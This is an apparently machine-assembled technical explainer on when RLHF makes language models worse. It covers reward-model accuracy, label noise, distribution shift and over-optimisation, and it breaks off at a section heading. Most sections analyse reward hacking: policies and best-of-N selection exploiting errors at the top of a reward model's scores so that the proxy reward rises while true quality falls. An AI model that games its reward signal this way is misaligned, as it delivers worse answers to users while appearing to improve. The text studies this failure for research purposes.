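# When reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a language model worse: reward model accuracy, distribution shift and validation

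## What does reinforcement learning from human feedback do, and what counts as a worse outcome?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict those comparisons, and the language model then trains to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone. It became famous with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, updated November 2026) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, a longer process that also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. AI judges now make many of the comparisons that people once made.

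The weak point is the reward model, whose scores stand in for what people want. The training raises those scores whether or not they are accurate. If they are inaccurate for the answers that the language model starts to write, the extra training can make the language model worse.

### The loop, followed through one prompt

The best-known early account of reinforcement learning from human feedback is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that only continued text, into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. One sample prompt is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

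GPT-3 might continue that line with more requests of the same sort. So in the first stage a contractor writes a good answer, and the model trains to reproduce it word by word. This training produces the starting model. InstructGPT's developers used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Researchers call a language model in this setting a policy, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers.

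In the second stage the starting model writes several answers to the career prompt and a labeller ranks them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so a single ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. These rankings are the preference data. The developers then fit a reward model, which is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer:

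$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Suppose the model scores two career answers at 1.2 and 0.2. The gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the first. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is 0.31; if the labeller chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the scores towards the opposite order. Only the gap matters. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the data contain no comparison between an answer to one prompt and an answer to another.

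The third stage needs no human labels. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the early work, makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score is the proxy reward. The quality it is meant to track is the true reward. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

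Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts. The second term penalizes KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. This divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the starting model. An answer that has become a hundred times more probable contributes 4.6 nats, which lowers its score by 0.46 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

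Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty for moving away from the starting model to limit over-optimisation, the stage of training at which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls. The penalty is the same whether training makes a better answer a hundred times more likely or makes a worse answer a hundred times more likely, because it contains no information about quality beyond what is in the starting model's probabilities.

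Developers can then collect rankings of the new policy's answers, refit the reward model and train the policy again. InstructGPT's developers did some of this, though most of their comparisons used answers from the first stage's fine-tuned models.

### Simpler uses of the same data

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model but skips the third stage. For the career prompt, the starting model might write 16 answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model's parameters don't change, but each reply takes as much computation as 16 answers.

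Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the preference data and drops the separate reward model. It rests on the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

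$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on existing preference pairs and, in its basic version, the policy generates no answers during training. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward model, implicit in the policy, so bad labels affect it too.

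### Where the data come from

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the same order as the labels. Guessing scores 50%. The measure ignores how far apart the model's scores for the two answers are. Some benchmarks use a harder format. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly requires the model to pick the one correct answer out of four, where guessing scores 25%. A reward model that ranked the correct answer above each wrong one 80% of the time, independently, would pick the correct answer out of four only 51% of the time, so scores from the two formats can't be compared directly.

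*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy relative to a set of prompts and a distribution of answer pairs. A reward model therefore has a separate accuracy for each collection of pairs, and five distributions matter in RLHF.

| Distribution | What it contains | In InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked prompts | The prompts in the preference data | About 33,000, from OpenAI's customers and from labellers |
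| Training prompts | The prompts on which the policy writes answers during reinforcement learning | About 31,000, all from customers |
| Deployment prompts | Whatever users send after release | Included customers' production traffic, which supplied no training data |
| Ranked answers | The answers that labellers compared | Mostly from models fine-tuned on examples, some from PPO policies |
| On-policy answers | Answers sampled from the policy as it now stands | Changed as PPO updated the policy |

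Prompt shift is a difference between the ranked prompts and either of the other two sets of prompts. Response shift is a difference between the ranked answers and the on-policy answers. InstructGPT had some of both. Its customer prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying models out, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Response shift was probably small at first, because the policy started out similar to the models whose answers people had ranked, but it could only grow unless people ranked newer answers. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead because, during training, the reward model scores only on-policy answers to the training prompts. Best-of-N is exposed to shift differently, because its answers always come from the unchanged starting model but it applies the reward model directly to the prompts that users send.

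### Two kinds of harm

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy's answers on deployment prompts. A run of RLHF can disappoint in two ways:

- It falls below the starting model: $J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The developer would have done better to stop after the first stage.
- It falls below a simpler method, such as DPO or best-of-N, that had the same preference data: $J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) < J(\pi_{\text{simple}})$. The developer paid for the harder method and got less.

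An RLHF run can do worse than another training method (the second harm) without doing worse than the starting model (the first). Suppose the starting model earns a true reward of 50, the RLHF policy 60 and a DPO policy 65. A developer who compares the RLHF policy only with the starting model sees a gain of ten points and has no reason to suspect that it scores five points below DPO. The reverse happens if poor preference data make every method score below the starting model and RLHF falls least.

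InstructGPT avoided the first harm on its developers' main measure. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the fine-tuned model of the same size 73.4% of the time. That result doesn't show whether InstructGPT avoided the second harm, at least in comparison with DPO, which was not published until 2023. Reports conflict on whether simpler methods do better, and a later section discusses them.

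Both definitions depend on what "true reward" means. In its announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI acknowledged an "alignment tax", meaning that training only on customers' tasks could worsen performance on others. Ouyang and colleagues measured drops in reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French-to-English translation for models that labellers clearly preferred. They compared these models with the original GPT-3, so the drops do not isolate the effect of the reinforcement learning stage. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the proxy reward and never fully restored scores on the two reading tests. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the updates worked better, although the models still trailed GPT-3 on translation and both reading tests. Because the same run was an improvement by one measure and a regression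 by another, a claim of harm should specify the measure and the model used for comparison.

### How to read an accuracy of 70%

Some of the apparent mistakes made by InstructGPT's reward models must be mistakes in the labels. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models matched the fifth group's rankings 69.6% of the time, which looks low, but the labellers matched one another only 72.6% of the time.

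A simple calculation separates the two. Assume that each pair has a right answer, that every label has the same chance $p$ of being right, and that labellers err independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.84$$

A perfect reward model would match a label exactly when the label was right, so it would score 84%. The ceiling is neither 100% nor the 73% at which labellers agree, since two fallible people disagree more often than one fallible person disagrees with the truth. For a reward model with true accuracy $q$,

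$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) = 0.696 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.79$$

The measured 70% thus corresponds to a true accuracy of about 79%. The reward models scored 72.4% on labellers who had contributed rankings to the training data, which corresponds to a true accuracy of about 83%, roughly that of one labeller.

An error rate of 16% in the labels is not unusual. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which also assumes that labels are flipped at random with equal probability, gives a range of 5% to 20% for most real annotation. Errors at this rate do not ruin a reward model by themselves. Random flips shrink the average gap between a better and a worse answer without reversing it, so enough data can still recover the order. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical work by Im and Li that reaches a similar conclusion, provided the data are well structured.

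The assumption of equal error rates is the weaker part, because people disagree most about answers of similar quality. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes noise in preference data as typically dependent on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulated both uniform label flips and flips concentrated on close pairs, and calls the second more realistic. In the extreme case, 45% of pairs are so clear that every label is right, and the other 55% are toss-ups. Labellers would still agree 73% of the time, but 73% would also be the highest score any reward model could expect, and one that scored 70% would be ordering about 93% of the clear pairs correctly. With less extreme mixtures, the highest expected score would be between 73% and 84%. The 79% is best treated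 as a rough conversion under one plausible assumption.

Labellers' errors may also not be independent, which can make the reward model look more accurate than it is. If most labellers share a bias, the reward model learns it and the test labels count it as correct. Agreement rates can't reveal this error, because they measure whether labellers are consistent with each other, and labellers who share a bias can agree and still be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues suspected something similar in their own data. InstructGPT often hedged at length on simple questions, and they thought this might be because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had learned that preference.

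A reward model with a true accuracy of 79% still ranks about one pair of responses in five in the wrong order, and the average doesn't show which ones.

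## How can a reward model that ranks most pairs correctly still make answers worse?

Pairwise accuracy gives every test pair the same weight, and most test pairs contain two ordinary answers. Optimisation by best-of-N or reinforcement learning depends far more on the answers with the highest scores. With 64 samples, best-of-N returns about half of its answers from the top 1% of the reward model's ranking, as Gui, Shao and colleagues point out in *Whether or Where?* (2026). A reward model can be wrong about that whole 1% and still score only slightly lower on an accuracy test.

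The reward model's errors also tend to be concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. An answer can get a very high score because it is very good or because the reward model overrates it, and picking the highest-scoring of many answers favours both. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. This effect makes the chosen answer less good than its score suggests, but doesn't by itself make the answer bad.

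People usually call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, traces the idea to a 1984 remark by Charles Goodhart about statistical regularities that collapse under pressure. The lecture also separates over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy earns more proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones.

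Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. Under some conditions, selecting answers by an imperfect score can keep producing better answers indefinitely.

### A case where more selection always helps

Suppose that the proxy reward and true reward of the starting model's answers are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is $\rho$. Take two answers at random. The reward model ranks them correctly when the difference in proxy reward has the same sign as the difference in true reward. Those two differences also have correlation $\rho$, and a standard result for Gaussian variables gives

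$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 70% therefore means $\rho = \sin(0.2\pi) \approx 0.59$.

An answer with proxy reward $s$ has an expected true reward of $\rho s$. Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest of $N$ proxy rewards, so its expected true reward is $\rho M_N$, where $M_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. $M_4$ is 1.03 and $M_{100}$ is 2.51, so with $\rho = 0.59$, best-of-4 gains 0.61 standard deviations of true reward and best-of-100 gains 1.47. The gains slow down because $M_N$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses to analyze best-of-N. But in this setting, expected true reward keeps rising with $N$, even though the reward model gets three pairs in ten wrong.

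The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective likewise raises average proxy reward by $1/\beta$ and average true reward by $\rho/\beta$, so weakening the penalty always helps.

Real scores are only roughly Gaussian. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots gold scores for 8,192 answers to each of four prompts against a Gaussian reference and finds systematic departures, particularly in the tails. These departures matter because best-of-N takes its answers from the upper tail.

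### The same reward model with a 1% defect

Now replace 1% of the answers with defective ones. They get higher proxy rewards than all the others, and their true reward is −3.

Defective answers barely lower the reward model's accuracy, from 70% to about 69%, because they are rare. Two random answers are both ordinary 98.01% of the time, and the reward model still ranks 70% of those pairs correctly. In 1.98% of pairs, exactly one answer is defective, and the reward model scores the defective one higher, which is almost always wrong. In the remaining 0.01%, both are defective, and the reward model ranks them correctly half the time.

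$$0.9801 \times 0.70 + 0.0198 \times 0.001 + 0.0001 \times 0.5 \approx 0.686$$

On a test set of 1,000 pairs, chance can shift measured accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, so a fall from 70% to 68.6% would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Best-of-N returns a defective answer whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$. Otherwise it does as well as before. The expected true reward is

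$$V(N) = 0.99^N \rho M_N - 3\,(1 - 0.99^N)$$

At $N = 4$ this is $0.961 \times 0.605 - 3 \times 0.039 = 0.46$. At $N = 100$ it is $0.366 \times 1.474 - 3 \times 0.634 = -1.36$.

| Samples (N) | Chance that the sample contains a defective answer | True reward without the defect | True reward with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 4% | +0.61 | +0.46 |
| 8 | 8% | +0.84 | +0.54 |
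| 16 | 15% | +1.04 | +0.44 |
| 35 | 30% | +1.24 | −0.02 |
| 100 | 63% | +1.47 | −1.36 |

The best setting is $N = 8$. A ninth sample would add about 0.036 if it were ordinary, but its 1% chance of being defective subtracts about 0.038. From $N = 36$ onwards the system does worse than the starting model, which is the first of the two harms.

A different reward model also has 68.6% accuracy, but its errors are purely Gaussian. Its correlation with true reward is 0.55, and best-of-100 gains 1.38, compared with a loss of 1.36 for the previous model used in the same way.

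Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective weights each answer by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, so mistakes near the top of the scale count exponentially more. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the resulting true reward when both rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The formula can be used to compare two reward models, one that reverses the order of the worse half of answers and one that reverses the order of the better half, with each leaving the other half unchanged. Each model misranks a pair only when both answers are in the reversed half, so each is 75% accurate. The starting model's average true reward is 0.50.

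| KL divergence | Perfect reward model | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 nats | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 nats | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.9 nats | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

When a reward model confuses good answers with one another, the policy improves a little during training and then falls back nearly to where it began. Confusing bad answers with one another does almost no harm.

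### What a low test error guarantees

These defects are constructed examples. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), a theoretical paper that its first author, Lukas Fluri, has summarised on LessWrong, examines whether enough preference data would rule them out. It defines a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward over the data distribution, divided by the true reward's range. A policy's regret is 0 if it is the best possible policy and 1 if it is the worst. The paper calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with average error below $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit $L$.

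If the data give every possible answer a positive probability, they are safe when $\epsilon$ is small enough. A version of this result for penalised training guarantees that the policy ends up better than the starting model, unless the starting model is already the best solution to the penalised problem with the true reward. A sufficiently low error therefore rules out the first harm.

The trouble is how low. For training without a penalty, the condition that Fluri and colleagues derive is, in its most generous form,

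$$\epsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \min_{x,y} D(x,y)$$

where $D(x,y)$ is the probability of a prompt and answer in the data. The rarest answer sets the standard. If it turns up once in a billion and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error must be below $7 \times 10^{-11}$ of the reward's range. They also show that the general condition is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so a cleverer proof wouldn't rescue it.

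For any fixed bound $\epsilon$ on a reward model's average error, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some bad policy's answers together make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data. A reward model can then give those answers the top score and match the true reward everywhere else. Its average error stays below $\epsilon$, but the policy that maximises its reward is the bad one. Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can be written in endless styles, and some, such as a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space, hardly appear in anyone's data. More data of the same kind may not help. If $\epsilon$ is 1% and there are a hundred bad policies with no answers in common, at least one policy's answers make up no more than 1% of the data, however the developers choose it.

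A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove that it can still occur in RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the starting model's own answers, provided each prompt has a bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to write. If the policy always gives an answer that the starting model gives with probability $p$, the KL penalty is $\beta \ln(1/p)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p$ at one in a million, that is 1.4 points of reward. A mistaken score more than 1.4 points above every other answer's would outweigh the penalty, but only about two comparisons in a million would include that answer. Making the answer a thousand times rarer adds just 0.7 points to the penalty, while making the mistake a thousand times rarer in a test set. For the 1% defect above, a policy that wrote only defective answers would incur a penalty of just 0.46 points.

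These worst-case theorems prove that dangerous reward models with low test error exist. Fluri is clear that they don't establish how often ordinary training produces one. They also concern the policy that is optimal for the reward model, which a real training run may never reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that mistakes about answers that are improbable under the starting model barely affect policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. An answer's influence on the update is proportional to its current probability, so an answer the policy almost never writes has almost no effect. The proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt, and its guarantee weakens exponentially with the length of training, but it still makes the one-in-a-million case somewhat less worrying. Mistakes are more worrying when they are rare enough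 for a test set to miss but common enough to affect training, as a 1% defect is.

### Very large errors and uneven ones

A reward model can overrate an answer by a little or a lot, which the 1% example ignored by treating answers as either defective or not, so it also matters how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and compares two cases. Light-tailed errors, such as Gaussian ones, become rarer at least exponentially fast as they get larger. Heavy-tailed errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential, so huge errors are unusual but not practically impossible.

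Heavy tails defeat the KL penalty in an odd way. Suppose that the chance of a proxy reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. The starting model then writes an answer that scores above 1,000 once in a billion attempts, and such answers average 1,500. Consider a policy that writes them 1% of the time and otherwise copies the starting model. It raises average proxy reward by about 15, and its divergence is only about

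$$0.01 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} \approx 0.16 \text{ nats}$$

If the threshold is raised to a million and the policy writes answers above it once in 100,000 attempts, the same 15-point gain requires a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, some policy can make the proxy reward arbitrarily large while keeping the divergence below any positive limit.

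If true reward is light-tailed, a policy that close to the starting model has nearly the same true reward, so training appears very successful but users get a model about as good as the old one. This is called "catastrophic Goodhart", a slightly overstated name because the theorem shows that true reward fails to improve, not that it falls. It still counts as the second harm if a simpler method would have improved the model.

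The opposite happens when errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. If true reward has no upper limit, it then grows without limit as the penalty shrinks, as in the Gaussian case above. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a compatible conclusion. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly under selection, while power-law errors can make it negative.

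Tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that the scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, have light tails. Its scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, though its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by about 13 nats and gain only 0.03 points. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

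Over-optimisation occurs in experiments that a later section describes, even though the light-tailed theorem implies it shouldn't. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the theorem assumes errors are independent of true reward, and real errors probably aren't.

Even a slight dependence between a reward model's errors and the quality of the answers can make most high-scoring answers bad. Suppose half of the answers are good and half are bad, and the errors are Gaussian. Good answers get scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Bad answers get scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, because the reward model is less consistent about them. The reward model scores the good answer higher in 67% of pairs that contain one good and one bad answer. But because the scores of bad answers are more spread out, bad answers outnumber good ones at high enough scores, despite their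 lower average. Above a score of 3, three in four answers are bad, and above 4, bad answers outnumber good ones by 17 to 1.

Gui and colleagues prove the general result that if errors are Gaussian but their variance depends on true reward, best-of-N converges, as $N$ grows, on the level of true reward where the variance is largest. If that level is below average, best-of-N is worse than picking an answer at random. They simulated six settings in which the worst answers had the noisiest scores, and true reward eventually fell in four of them. In one of those four, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports that dependence between goal and error doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. Given the examples above, that can't hold for every form of dependence.

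### The possible shapes of the true-reward curve

Khalaf and colleagues ask what true reward can do as selection becomes stronger. Replace each proxy reward by its rank $u$ among the starting model's answers, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of answers at that rank. Best-of-N then has an expected true reward of

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

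The theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" lists four shapes for the curve: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start. The shape depends on whether $Q$ slopes up or down at the two ends of the ranking. Despite the theorem's title, steady improvement is possible, and it occurs whenever $Q$ never falls. A reward model can be very noisy and still meet that condition.

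Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ can have as many turns as $Q$ has, but no more. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve turns at most once, which is true if $Q$ has a single peak but not in general. A second turn appears if the 1% example also includes one superb answer in ten million that outscores even the defective ones. True reward then rises until $N = 8$, falls towards −3, and climbs again as $N$ reaches the millions.

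The value of one more sample shows where the turns come from:

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

An extra sample changes the result only if the reward model ranks it above all the earlier ones. The weight $u^N(1-u)$, which is the chance that the first $N$ answers all rank below $u$ and the new one ranks above it, peaks at $u = N/(N+1)$. The effect of the extra sample therefore depends mostly on the ranking around the 80th percentile at $N = 4$, and around the 99th at $N = 100$. A defect confined to the top share $\delta$ of the ranking has little effect until $N$ approaches $1/\delta$, unless it is very severe, so a successful trial with 10 samples is weak evidence about what will happen with 1,000.

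Khalaf and colleagues deliberately made true reward rise and then fall as best-of-N chose from more answers. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and set the proxy reward equal to the true reward, except among the highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, a method that picked answers at random but favored higher scores earned 10% more true reward than best-of-N from about 50 samples.

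### Which errors do the damage

Some reward model errors are harmless at any size, such as a constant added to every score, which leaves the ranking intact (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). Shang and colleagues find that mistakes about answers with below-average proxy reward also seldom matter, because training makes those answers less likely anyway. The exception is an excellent answer that the reward model underrates. An unfairly low score for a mediocre answer that the policy often writes can even speed up training, which might otherwise get stuck on that answer.

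Pairwise accuracy doesn't directly measure where a reward model's errors fall or how much harm they do. The damaging errors are those that rank bad answers above good ones near the top of the ranking, among answers that the policy writes often enough to appear in samples. They do more harm when the bad answers are much worse than average, and when the reward model's scores are noisiest for bad answers.

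Low ranking accuracy may still be a decent warning sign. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of the ranking was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With three of those reward models, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, any selection made the code worse, lowering correctness by 8 to 17 percentage points at $N = 32$. Low ranking accuracy was about as good as a direct measurement of the top of the ranking at identifying the cases where limiting $N$ would help. Reward models that rank the top answers badly seem to usually rank the others badly too. But the researchers measured accuracy on the same tasks they used for selection, which is a more favorable test than relying on a general benchmark, and pools of 32 answers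 are too small to rule out a defect that appears in one answer in a thousand.

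## How inaccurate must a reward model be before training does harm?

In the most direct test of this question, reinforcement learning made the language model clearly worse than it was before training only when the reward model ranked answers worse than chance. But even some of the most accurate reward models in the test produced policies that scored four to six points below a DPO model.

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict the results of PPO. They used 17 reward models to train the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example answers. The average score on nine standard tasks served as the true reward. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a DPO model trained on the institute's main set of preference data averaged 60.3. A PPO policy that scores below 54.1 therefore shows the first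 harm, and one that scores below 60.3 shows the second.

### Reward models that matched the policy

Twelve of the reward models were built from Tulu models and trained on preference data that covered the PPO prompts. Nine were trained with ordinary labels. For the other three, the researchers deliberately flipped labels so that the worse answer was marked as better. The last two rows of the table below cover the five reward models that did not match the policy.

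Guessing scores 25% on RewardBench 2 and 50% on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench | Policy after PPO | Change from 54.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched, ordinary labels | 49.8 to 68.7 | 76.2 to 85.9 | 59.5 to 60.7 | +5.4 to +6.6 |
| Matched, flipped labels | 42.0 | 67.9 | 56.4 | +2.3 |
| Matched, flipped labels | 21.9 | 54.2 | 54.2 | +0.1 |
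| Matched, flipped labels | 6.1 | 21.9 | 38.0 | −16.1 |
| Three with a different base model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 88.6 to 89.3 | 54.5 to 56.4 | +0.4 to +2.3 |
| Two with different preference data | 65.6 to 66.7 | 87.1 to 88.3 | 57.0 to 58.5 | +2.9 to +4.4 |

The reward model that scored 21.9% was roughly guessing, and the policy performed about as well after PPO as before. The one that scored 6.1% chose the correct answer far less often than chance, so it had learned something close to the reverse of the right preferences. The policy trained with it lost 16 points, which was the only clear case of the first harm in the 17 runs.

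Among the nine matched reward models with ordinary labels, accuracy made no visible difference to the policy's score. The reward model with 49.8% accuracy produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the one with 68.7% accuracy produced a policy that scored 59.8. The correlation between reward model accuracy and policy score is about −0.26. Two of the nine had the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, so gaps of less than a point are probably noise.

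Across all 12 matched runs the correlation is 0.88, almost entirely because of the three reward models with flipped labels. A benchmark can seem to predict very well when the sample includes very inaccurate reward models, without helping a developer choose among the models they would seriously consider.

PPO matched DPO with a reward model that scored 49.8% on RewardBench 2, but not with one that scored 42.0%. The lower-scoring model was trained on flipped labels, while the other was trained on ordinary labels but aggressively, with three passes through the data at a high learning rate. On a benchmark built from people's votes in Chatbot Arena, the flipped-label model was more accurate (62.2% to 59.5%), and it was also slightly better at picking the best of 16 answers. Yet PPO gained only 2.3 points with it, compared with 6.1 with the other model, so the kind of error mattered as well as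 the amount.

### High scores and small gains

Three of the mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which descends from the same Llama base model as Tulu 3 8B. All three scored higher on RewardBench 2 than any matched reward model, and their policies gained between 0.4 and 2.3 points. A developer who chose the reward model with the highest benchmark score would have ended up with a policy that scored 54.5, the worst result from any of the 14 reward models with ordinary labels. Across those 14, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72.

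One Llama-based reward model had the same preference data, learning rate and number of training passes as two of the Tulu-based ones, so comparing them isolates the effect of the base model. The Llama-based model scored about ten points higher on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it reached only 56.4, against 59.5 and 60.3 for the policies trained with the other two. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs that used Llama-based reward models under a weaker KL penalty.

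The three Llama-based reward models worked well for choosing among the starting model's answers. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt from the starting model and kept the one with the highest score, these three gave the best results of all 17. Across a larger group of 113 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results was 0.87. The problem with the Llama-based models appeared only when a policy was trained against their scores. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from their own base model. This might push a Tulu policy in an unhelpful direction, though they did not test whether it explains the gap. Low reward variance, which the next section covers, is another possible explanation. Razin and colleagues found that a perfectly accurate reward model could do worse than less accurate ones if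 its scores were too close together.

The other two mismatched reward models had the right base model but were trained only on the Skywork preference mixture. Their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a difference in prompts, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of prompts because the mixtures also differ in answers, labels and size. The Tulu mixture has about 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, including some answers from the starting model. The Skywork mixture has about 80,000 comparisons from existing datasets. A later section covers better evidence on prompt shift.

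All five mismatched runs show the second harm. None clearly shows the first, although a gain of 0.4 points is too small to count as an improvement.

### What the best checkpoint can hide

Each PPO result is the score of the best checkpoint from its run. If a policy peaked at 60 and then fell to 50, the results would show 60. The experiment therefore can't show how often over-optimisation occurred.

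Reporting the best checkpoint also makes runs that achieve nothing look like improvements. If ten checkpoints all have a true score of 54.1, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest measured score will be about 54.9 on average. The runs that scored 54.2 and 54.5 could easily have made the model slightly worse. The comparison with DPO slightly favours PPO for the same reason, because the DPO score comes from one finished model. The fall to 38.0 is all the more convincing because that was the run's best checkpoint.

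### Why random errors do harm only below chance

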